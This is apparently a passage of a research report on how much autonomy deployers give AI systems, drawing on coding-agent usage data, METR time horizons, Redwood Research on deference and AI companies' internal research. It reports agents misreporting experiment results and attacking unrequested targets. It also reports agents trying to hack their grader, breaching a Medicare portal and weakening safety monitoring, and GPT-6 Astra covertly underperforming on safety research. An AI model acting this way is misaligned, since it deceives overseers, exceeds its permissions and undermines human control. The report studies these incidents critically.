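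With the task, the people and the rule unchanged, switching to the newer model raises the share of cases decided without a person from about 55% to 86%. This is a clear example of capability raising autonomy, although it is a prediction about a deployer who cares only about accuracy, not a record of what any deployer did. If people kept the final say on every case, Agarwal and colleagues predict that accuracy with the newer model would be 83.0%, more than three points below the AI alone. A firm might decide to leave people out entirely, since the 0.4-point gain from keeping them may not cover their wages.

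People did worse than the AI mainly because they were overconfident. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was confident it was true than when the AI was uncertain, but this had only a small effect on the quality of their judgment. An earlier study of radiologists found distrust of the AI but no overconfidence, so the remedy may differ between amateurs and professionals.

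### Chess

Chess programs have been better than their human judges for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but people remained useful partners to chess programs for years afterwards. In a 2005 tournament open to any mix of people and computers, two amateurs with ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who had programs of their own. The amateurs were skilled at comparing different programs' suggestions and choosing which positions to examine more deeply. As the programs improved, this help lost nearly all its value, and a person who overrules a leading program today will usually choose a worse move.

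People could therefore still help chess programs play better at least eight years after the programs had surpassed them. That period may be shorter or longer in other fields. Chess programs can play millions of games against themselves, every game has a clear result, and a lost game does no harm. People also did not hand chess over to the machines. Tournaments for human players ban computer help, and audiences still prefer to watch people. Chess is good evidence that a reviewer's contribution can fall to almost nothing, but weak evidence about whether deployers will then give up control.

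### What a good record leaves out

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. A deployer needs an answer key to find out that an AI is right 95% of the time, and for many important decisions there isn't one. Nobody can look up whether a plan for making the next AI system safe will work. Developers also find it easier to train AI on tasks they can check. On other tasks, they may reward answers that merely look right.

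Even when an answer key exists, a good enough AI can be more accurate than the key. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. The AI was better than its score suggested, but a flawed key could also hide the AI's errors if both gave the same wrong answer.

People's judgment may also get worse on unfamiliar tasks, so they shouldn't necessarily take over there. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study in which people working with an AI failed to beat the AI alone, even on examples unlike those it had learned from. The 83% figure for disputes could be too high or too low on such tasks, and nobody would know which.

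Shared errors are another problem. If three AIs are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote among them is right 99.3% of the time. A vote among three copies of one AI that make identical errors is still right only 95% of the time. If a bank replaces a thousand loan officers, who make different mistakes, with a thousand copies of an AI, the copies may all wrongly approve the same kind of loan on the same day.

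Someone can also exploit a shared weakness on purpose. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human champion. Pelrine used a strategy that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. KataGo's excellent record against normal opponents had not revealed this weakness.

Finally, an AI can be accurate without having good intentions. A bookkeeper who is stealing from a firm can still record 9,999 out of 10,000 entries correctly. The example of the 1,000 questions assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to what is at stake. But the kind of system Carlsmith fears could answer honestly except when a false answer would benefit it, and its average accuracy would hardly change.

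Testing can only partly rule this out. If an AI commits no harmful acts in 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its true rate of harmful acts could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, it would commit 300 harmful acts in 100,000 decisions. This limit holds only if the AI behaves the same way in use as in tests.

### What would justify near-complete deference

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Redwood Research, which works on the risk of AI systems turning against their developers, considers a much larger handover. It starts from a forecast similar to the one in Apollo's playbook, that avoiding deference will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as AI improves. Full deference here means that AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the dangers of AI and choosing a strategy. People could no longer rely on being able to stop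 those systems if they turned out to be hostile.

Deferring to AI systems is justified only if they are not scheming, that is, secretly working against people while appearing to cooperate. They must do honest, competent work on problems that nobody can check, and their judgment should be about as good as that of the best human experts on AI safety. They must also accept correction and shutdown by some group of people, and leave lasting questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, for people to decide. They must keep meeting these conditions through the equivalent of decades of human work, done by perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies.

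Redwood Research hopes that the first systems, even if imperfect, would be good enough to make their successors more trustworthy, and that those successors would do the same in turn. This plan depends heavily on the starting point. After ten generations, flaws that halve each time fall to about a thousandth of their original level, while flaws that grow by a tenth each time reach 2.6 times that level. Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance of success above 90%, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. This guess assumes that people have already solved much of the problem.

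Redwood Research also recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme without anyone noticing. Beyond a certain point, then, greater capability is a reason to trust a system less, whereas in the yes-or-no example every increase strengthened the case for deference.

Developers would check these conditions mainly by testing how the systems behave. Redwood Research expects such tests to help developers improve the systems but not to provide much assurance, because the real work would be larger than any rehearsal and would include tasks too risky to try out. The tests would also be misleading if a system was scheming, a problem the proposal mostly assumes developers have dealt with separately. Redwood Research argues that deferring in a rush may be the best option left if there is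 no time, but says it would carry huge risks and that buying more time would be much better.

Deference can also be partial. People could let AI run experiments while keeping strategic decisions for themselves. Redwood Research expects such arrangements to matter well before anyone considers full deference.

### The case for refusing

Someone can accept that an AI is usually right and still refuse to let it make the final decision. A deployer who defers to an AI on invoices can take back control after a bad month, but people who defer to it on everything may be unable to. They have to weigh the small chance of a permanent loss against the many ordinary decisions the AI would improve. The veto in the irreversible transfer example was worth keeping for the same reason, even though the AI was right in most disputes.

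Some decisions also have no right answer, so an AI can't be better than people at finding it. An AI may predict the effects of a tax more accurately than any parliament, but how much inequality to accept depends on what people want. Redwood Research reserves the largest of these questions for people, but smaller choices about values come up in everyday work. One of its examples is how persuasive an AI should be when it lobbies a government.

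If people refuse to defer to an AI, someone else has to do the work. Redwood Research points out that human safety researchers disagree deeply, so leaving them in charge doesn't guarantee good judgment either. It considers alternatives such as a decades-long pause, but thinks they would be harder to achieve.

Refusing to defer for now is easier to defend than refusing forever. Suppose full deference today carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and two more years of research would cut this to 5%. Waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of some other catastrophe during those two years is below about 5%. One of the main risks of waiting is that a rival hands over control to a worse system first. An agreement among developers to wait would reduce that risk.

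## Usage records from coding agents

A programmer who uses a coding agent decides many times a day how much to let it do, and the company that runs the agent can record those decisions. As a result, some of the most detailed figures on how much autonomy people grant AI systems at work come from coding. Many come from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code reads files, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer.

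### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses records from Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build its model Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link one action to the next. It can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, so the paper's evidence on how long agents work alone comes from Claude Code.

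Anthropic measured that time in turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

| Measure | From | To | What Anthropic compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | Late September 2025 and early January 2026 |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds | The same months |
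| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with under 50 sessions and users with 750 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | Users with about 10 sessions and experienced users |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August and December 2025 |

The near-doubling at the 99.9th percentile describes very unusual turns, since only one turn in a thousand is longer. Almost every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. Anthropic's explanation is that new users kept arriving and they give Claude less latitude, which would hide a rise among established users. That is plausible, but the median would also stay flat if most requests were small.

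Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. Turns get shorter when a faster model does the same job and longer when users hand over bigger jobs.

### Growth between model releases

The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model. This is evidence that autonomy doesn't rise only because models get better. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the tool and tried more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself improved.

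A smooth rise in turn length doesn't rule out a slower effect of capability. If users take two months to discover what a new model can do, and a new model arrives every two months, turns could lengthen smoothly even though better models cause the whole rise.

From mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter. Anthropic points out that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. New users alone could produce this drop. Suppose one turn in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes, and all of these come from experienced users. If new users then double the total number of turns but add no long ones, only one turn in 2,000 lasts that long, and the 99.9th percentile falls below 45 minutes even though nobody has changed their behaviour. A change in who was using Claude Code could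 likewise explain part of the earlier rise.

The figures for Anthropic's own staff more strongly support capability as an explanation. Interventions per session fell by 39% between August and December, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. We would expect this pattern if deployers review less as errors become rarer. But the staff also had four more months of practice by December, and Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of capability.

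Autonomy also varies with the product. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, another of its agents. Among conversations that used Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Anthropic concludes that the product is probably more important than the model, although people may pick Claude Code when they already intend to hand over the whole job.

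### From approving to interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn this off, and the share of sessions in which they do rises gradually with experience, from 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily, but acknowledges that some users may just be adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

Some of the rise could also come from differences in who keeps using the tool. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 16 of the first group and 24 of the second are still active months later, the share who auto-approve has risen from 20% to 40% even though no one has changed their habits. The long-term users in Anthropic's study were also unusually heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the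 study was published had averaged about five a day.

Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often. Anthropic argues that this reflects a change in how they supervise. Users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while those who let Claude act without approval interrupt when something goes wrong. This change fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people would keep control by means other than approval.

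It is harder to tell how well users supervise Claude, because they interrupt it for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic analysed 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to continue alone. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns. That could be good oversight if they caught nearly all the turns that needed interrupting, but Anthropic didn't measure how many they caught.

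Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so a developer can use training to limit an agent's autonomy even as the agent becomes more capable. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

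In the API sample, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic gives two likely reasons. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come mainly from experienced users. If the first reason is right, human involvement will fall further as agents take on longer tasks, even if attitudes to oversight stay the same.

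Most actions in the sample were fairly safe. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Few groups of actions scored high for both risk and autonomy. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort than testing code, which could slow the growth of trust in agents in those fields.

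### How approval became automatic

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic says approving so many prompts leads to approval fatigue, as the experiments on complacency give good reason to expect.

The 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove it, though. Suppose Claude proposes 1,000 actions, and a careful reader would refuse 80 of them. One user reads every prompt and refuses 70 of those 80. Another clicks without reading and refuses 70 actions at random, of which only about six are bad. Both accept 93% of the prompts. To tell the two users apart, Anthropic would have to know which actions were bad, for instance by planting some.

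Users who were tired of approval prompts could run the agent in an isolated environment, which takes effort to set up, or turn the prompts off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Anthropic then offered auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share let through could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In one incident of this kind from Anthropic's internal log, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of code from a remote repository.

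Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all approval prompts, but arguably worse for people who check every action carefully. Whether oversight improves overall therefore depends on which users switch. Careful users give the agent more autonomy when they switch, because they no longer approve each step. Anthropic also warns that the mode is no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

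Auto mode also makes checking worthwhile for a deployer at error rates too low to justify paying a human reviewer, because a model can check an action faster than a person can, and probably for much less money. A firm could end up with more checks than before and almost no people doing them.

### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that Claude could handle significantly more autonomy than users give it, a gap known as a deployment overhang. One reason is that the longest turns grew between model releases, which suggests that existing models could already have worked alone for longer. If so, autonomy could keep rising for some time even if developers stopped improving their models.

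Anthropic also compares its figures with those of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, though the gap seems to suggest that the model can work with much more autonomy than it is given in practice.

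For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives an AI agent a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent can work alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a 4.9-hour task in 42 minutes, and the apparent gap would disappear.

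METR's tests also differ from real use in that nobody interrupts the agent and its mistakes have no real consequences. In Claude Code, many turns are short because the user asked for something small, such as a one-line change, and not because the user is withholding autonomy from a model that could work for hours.

Few deployers would leave an agent unsupervised on work it gets wrong half the time, unless automatic tests could catch the failures and the agent could try again. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. METR's first estimate of this horizon for Opus 4.5 was just 27 minutes. The size of the overhang therefore depends on how often a deployer can tolerate failure, and there may be no overhang for a deployer who needs 99% reliability.

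METR's original tests are no longer hard enough to measure newer models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities (METR, 2026).

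METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

The growth rate of these horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Any estimate of the overhang depends on the length of the horizons, so such an error would affect it too.

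Some people think the overhang is much smaller than METR's figures suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's results with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). But agents can complete some much longer tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents independently complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. An agent can therefore complete about half of its tasks of that length and still be less than 80% reliable on half-hour tasks.

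Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, including the two that lead its capability index. None met the standard it expects of employees. Users who give agents little autonomy on work like this may be judging them correctly.

### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The decisions were about either planning (what to do and what would count as finished) or execution (such as which files to change and what code to write).

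On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A user can approve every command in a session and still leave most execution decisions to Claude, so counting approvals would make Claude look far less autonomous than counting decisions would. The difference between approving and deciding resembles Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority.

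The 70% and 20% are averages over seven months, so they don't show whether Claude's share was growing. But over those months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, including deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. These estimates are coarse, but they fit the expectation that better systems get more valuable tasks. Mistakes in deploying software can also reach customers immediately, so there may be more reason than before to review some of this work.

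Claude did more per instruction for people who knew the subject. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Much of this gap probably comes from other differences between their sessions. After controlling for factors such as the kind of work, its value and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up its five-level expertise scale went with about 9% more actions. Compounded over all four steps, that is about 41% more actions, compared with a raw difference of 140%.

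Experts' sessions also reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, about twice as often as novices' sessions. So the people who hand over the most work per instruction seem to be relatively good at directing it, which is more reassuring than if novices handed over the most.

Experienced users may still check a smaller share of what Claude does. If a newcomer interrupts 5% of turns and each turn has five actions, they interrupt once per 100 actions. If an experienced user interrupts 9% of turns with 12 actions each, they interrupt once per 133. The comparison is rough because the February study measured experience by the number of sessions and the June study measured expertise in the task, but it shows how interruptions per turn could rise while supervision per action fell.

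### OpenAI's records

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analyse usage of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. They find that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

That increase may exaggerate the change in what people delegate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is for such a long task. A user who sends 10 requests has about a 1% chance of including one, and a user who sends 100 has about a 10% chance. The share of users with a long task could rise almost tenfold just because people use Codex more. They would be giving the agent more work in total, but not trusting it with a higher proportion of long tasks.

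Johnston and colleagues also find that, at some point each week, more than 10% of users manage three or more Codex agents at once. Someone who supervises three agents can give each only a third of their attention, on average. This could reduce effective oversight even if permissions stay the same, since people in the flight simulator missed more of a machine's errors when they had other tasks.

### Limits of the vendors' records

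Each company can study only its own customers, and neither Claude Code nor Codex is typical of AI systems in general. Anthropic advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its data on experienced users give that advice some support, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, because the requirement would make its product slower to use.

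Claude assigned most of the labels in Anthropic's studies, judging how complex a task was, how risky an action was and whether a person was involved. Privacy rules kept researchers from inspecting the underlying data. In the checks they could make, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The February study's estimate that 73% of tool calls involved a human in some way is therefore probably too high. If one in ten of those labels were wrong, the true figure would be about 66%. However, a customer may have someone review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

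The June study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which a program starts Claude Code and no person takes part in the session. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. If a firm moved half of its coding work from interactive sessions to automatic nightly runs, its agents would become much more autonomous, but the split of decisions in the remaining interactive sessions could stay the same.

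## What AI companies report about AI in their own research

An AI company that uses its own models for research is an unusual deployer. Because it built the model, it can change the model's training as well as its permissions, and it can use the model before customers have access. The company also gains more than money, because a model that speeds up research helps it build the next one sooner. Few people outside the company can find out what the model is allowed to do.

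If autonomy rises with capability anywhere, it should rise in AI companies' own research. Evidence that these companies restrict their own models would therefore count heavily against the claim, but we could infer less about hospitals or banks from evidence that they give the models more freedom.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment means making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can differ from a public release. The internal system may have weaker safeguards and wider affordances and permissions, and staff or other AI systems may have privileged access to it. The company may also use it for its most valuable work, above all AI research.

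According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. A model that can do all of this affects what later models will be like, so its mistakes or sabotage could persist after it is replaced.

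According to Stix and colleagues, AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, and automating their work would help the leading company extend its lead. They also thought companies might keep their best systems off the market to protect such a lead. By late 2026 this had happened only partly. Companies had unreleased models but also sold access to very strong ones.

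Stix and colleagues wrote mainly about what could happen and acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how companies used AI internally. They recommended that each company limit who can use its most advanced systems, test those systems for scheming before internal use, and set up a board to oversee how staff use them.

### What the law misses

Product laws usually apply once a company sells something. Kwon and Casper examined three laws and one bill as they stood in January 2026 and found that each left gaps for AI systems that companies use only internally.

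| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and companies decide which changes are big enough to require a new assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Applies to "extensive" internal use without defining it, and nobody independently verifies the company's summaries |
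| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | The same two gaps |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Only once a company releases the system | No enforcement for a system used only in-house |

The two state laws require a summary of internal use every quarter. A company could retrain a model, connect it to other systems and widen its permissions several times between summaries. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators also need information to know which company to investigate, but would get that information only by investigating. By contrast, nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

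Internal systems also lack the check that customers provide. If a public chatbot misbehaves, users complain and journalists write about it. Employees may notice the same behaviour in an internal system, but they have fewer ways to make it public.

### How much of the work AI does

Most of what outsiders know comes from figures that the companies choose to publish, and these figures measure quite different things.

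| Company | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Google | AI generated more than a quarter of new code | 2024 |
| Anthropic | AI generated about 90% of internal code | Reported by January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation | Mid-August 2026 |
| OpenAI | The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used over $600 of AI a day at public prices | Mid-August 2026 |
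| OpenAI | People intervened at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully | Six months to summer 2026 |

The share of code written by AI is the best-known figure companies report and perhaps the least informative. If engineers used to write 1,000 lines a day and agents now add 9,000, AI writes 90% of the code even though the engineers write as much as before. The figure also doesn't show who decided what to build or who checked the code. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) observes that researchers increasingly have AI systems write the tests and check the code too. A company could therefore stay at 90% for years while people read less and less of the code.

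OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) has better measures. Total agent running time was below total human working time before June, then rose rapidly to 3.1 times as much. This ratio limits how closely people can supervise agents. Even if everyone in the organisation spent the whole working day supervising them, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour that an agent ran. Some of those hours probably need little attention, for instance when an agent is waiting for an experiment to finish.

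In the same report, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research "intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, but that measure probably understates their influence on planning, because a one-page plan can guide the writing of a million words of code.

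The intervention figure, the most direct evidence of human review, covers only successful tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. If agents succeeded at 60% of four- to eight-hour tasks and people intervened in half of those successes, the agents would finish only 30% of such tasks alone. By this measure, researchers still had good reason to supervise the agents.

How closely people need to watch agents depends on the job. Udinmwen reports from OpenAI's November figures that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If that difference is stable, OpenAI can sensibly set autonomy by task rather than company-wide, letting agents watch training runs overnight and keeping engineers on the inference code.

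### Outside measurements at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the increase to AI. On that estimate, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

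The doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

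Researchers who read every line an agent wrote could still work faster with it, so a faster pace doesn't measure autonomy. But when the pace doubles, a company that waits a week for a reviewer loses as much progress as it used to lose in two, which strengthens the competitive pressure to stop waiting.

Anthropic has a written threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company will treat the threshold as met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic had already met it.

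In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey.

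Such disputes matter because a company that sets its own threshold and judges when it has been crossed can delay the stricter rules that follow. Anthropic at least gave outsiders access and let them disagree publicly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded the weakness of voluntary disclosure, saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

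### Giving an agent a whole project

Company figures mostly concern tasks that a researcher has already defined. Two 2026 studies tested whether agents could take over a researcher's whole job, and both found that agents could not yet do it well.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

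OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for this. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Both wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

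The misleading write-ups may matter more for autonomy than the low scores. A company can let an agent try 100 ideas, even if 99 fail, as long as the agent reports each failure honestly. If the agent presents all 100 as successes, a researcher has to check every one. In the simple model of review, misleading write-ups raise both the error rate and the effort each check takes, so it isn't obvious whether the company should check more or stop using agents for such work.

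Newer models did better but had probably seen the human technique during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that technique, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results, so even agents that know a technique can struggle to carry it out. These results cover only one technique, and models might come closer to matching another.

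In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model access and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded its work as if reviewing for a leading conference.

The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In each run, the agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

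This case offers some evidence on whether AI could replace human reviewers. The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. They never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agent responded by adding caveats and carrying on. So in this case AI review detected the problems, but the process lacked someone with the judgment to abandon the approach and start again.

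Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own preferred answers to the same questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI will spread slowly, also co-wrote the study. However, a second run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports similar results. Its agents chose their own questions and wrote five complete papers, but AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low.

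These results are compatible with a doubling of research speed, because a company can get much faster by delegating code, experiments and monitoring while people choose the questions and judge the answers. OpenAI describes roughly this division of labour, and the experiments suggest that the company has good reasons for it besides caution. But the experiments used models that had fallen behind the best ones by December 2026, so the division may change soon.

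### OpenAI's incidents

Agents can also take autonomy that nobody gave them. In spring 2026, METR studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

That summer OpenAI had a serious incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Ball's summary of Amodei's description, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

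Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, around when agent hours overtook human hours in OpenAI's research organisation. More use would produce more incidents even if agents misbehaved no more often per hour. The count can't show whether the hourly rate rose, because it includes only cases that OpenAI found and published.

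In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California law requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York law requires it within 72 hours. In October OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

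OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a different problem. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capability research. It did not tell anyone that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

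The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no such gap, so the more capable model deserved less trust on this kind of work. The gap was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. The researchers would then at least have known to assign the work elsewhere.

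The finding weakens one of OpenAI's reasons for automating research. In September OpenAI argued that an automated researcher could also work on safety and help make later systems trustworthy. But if a model does capability research at full strength and safety research at only five-eighths strength, automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. OpenAI did catch the problem by running matched tasks, a method other companies could copy.

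### What OpenAI restricted afterwards

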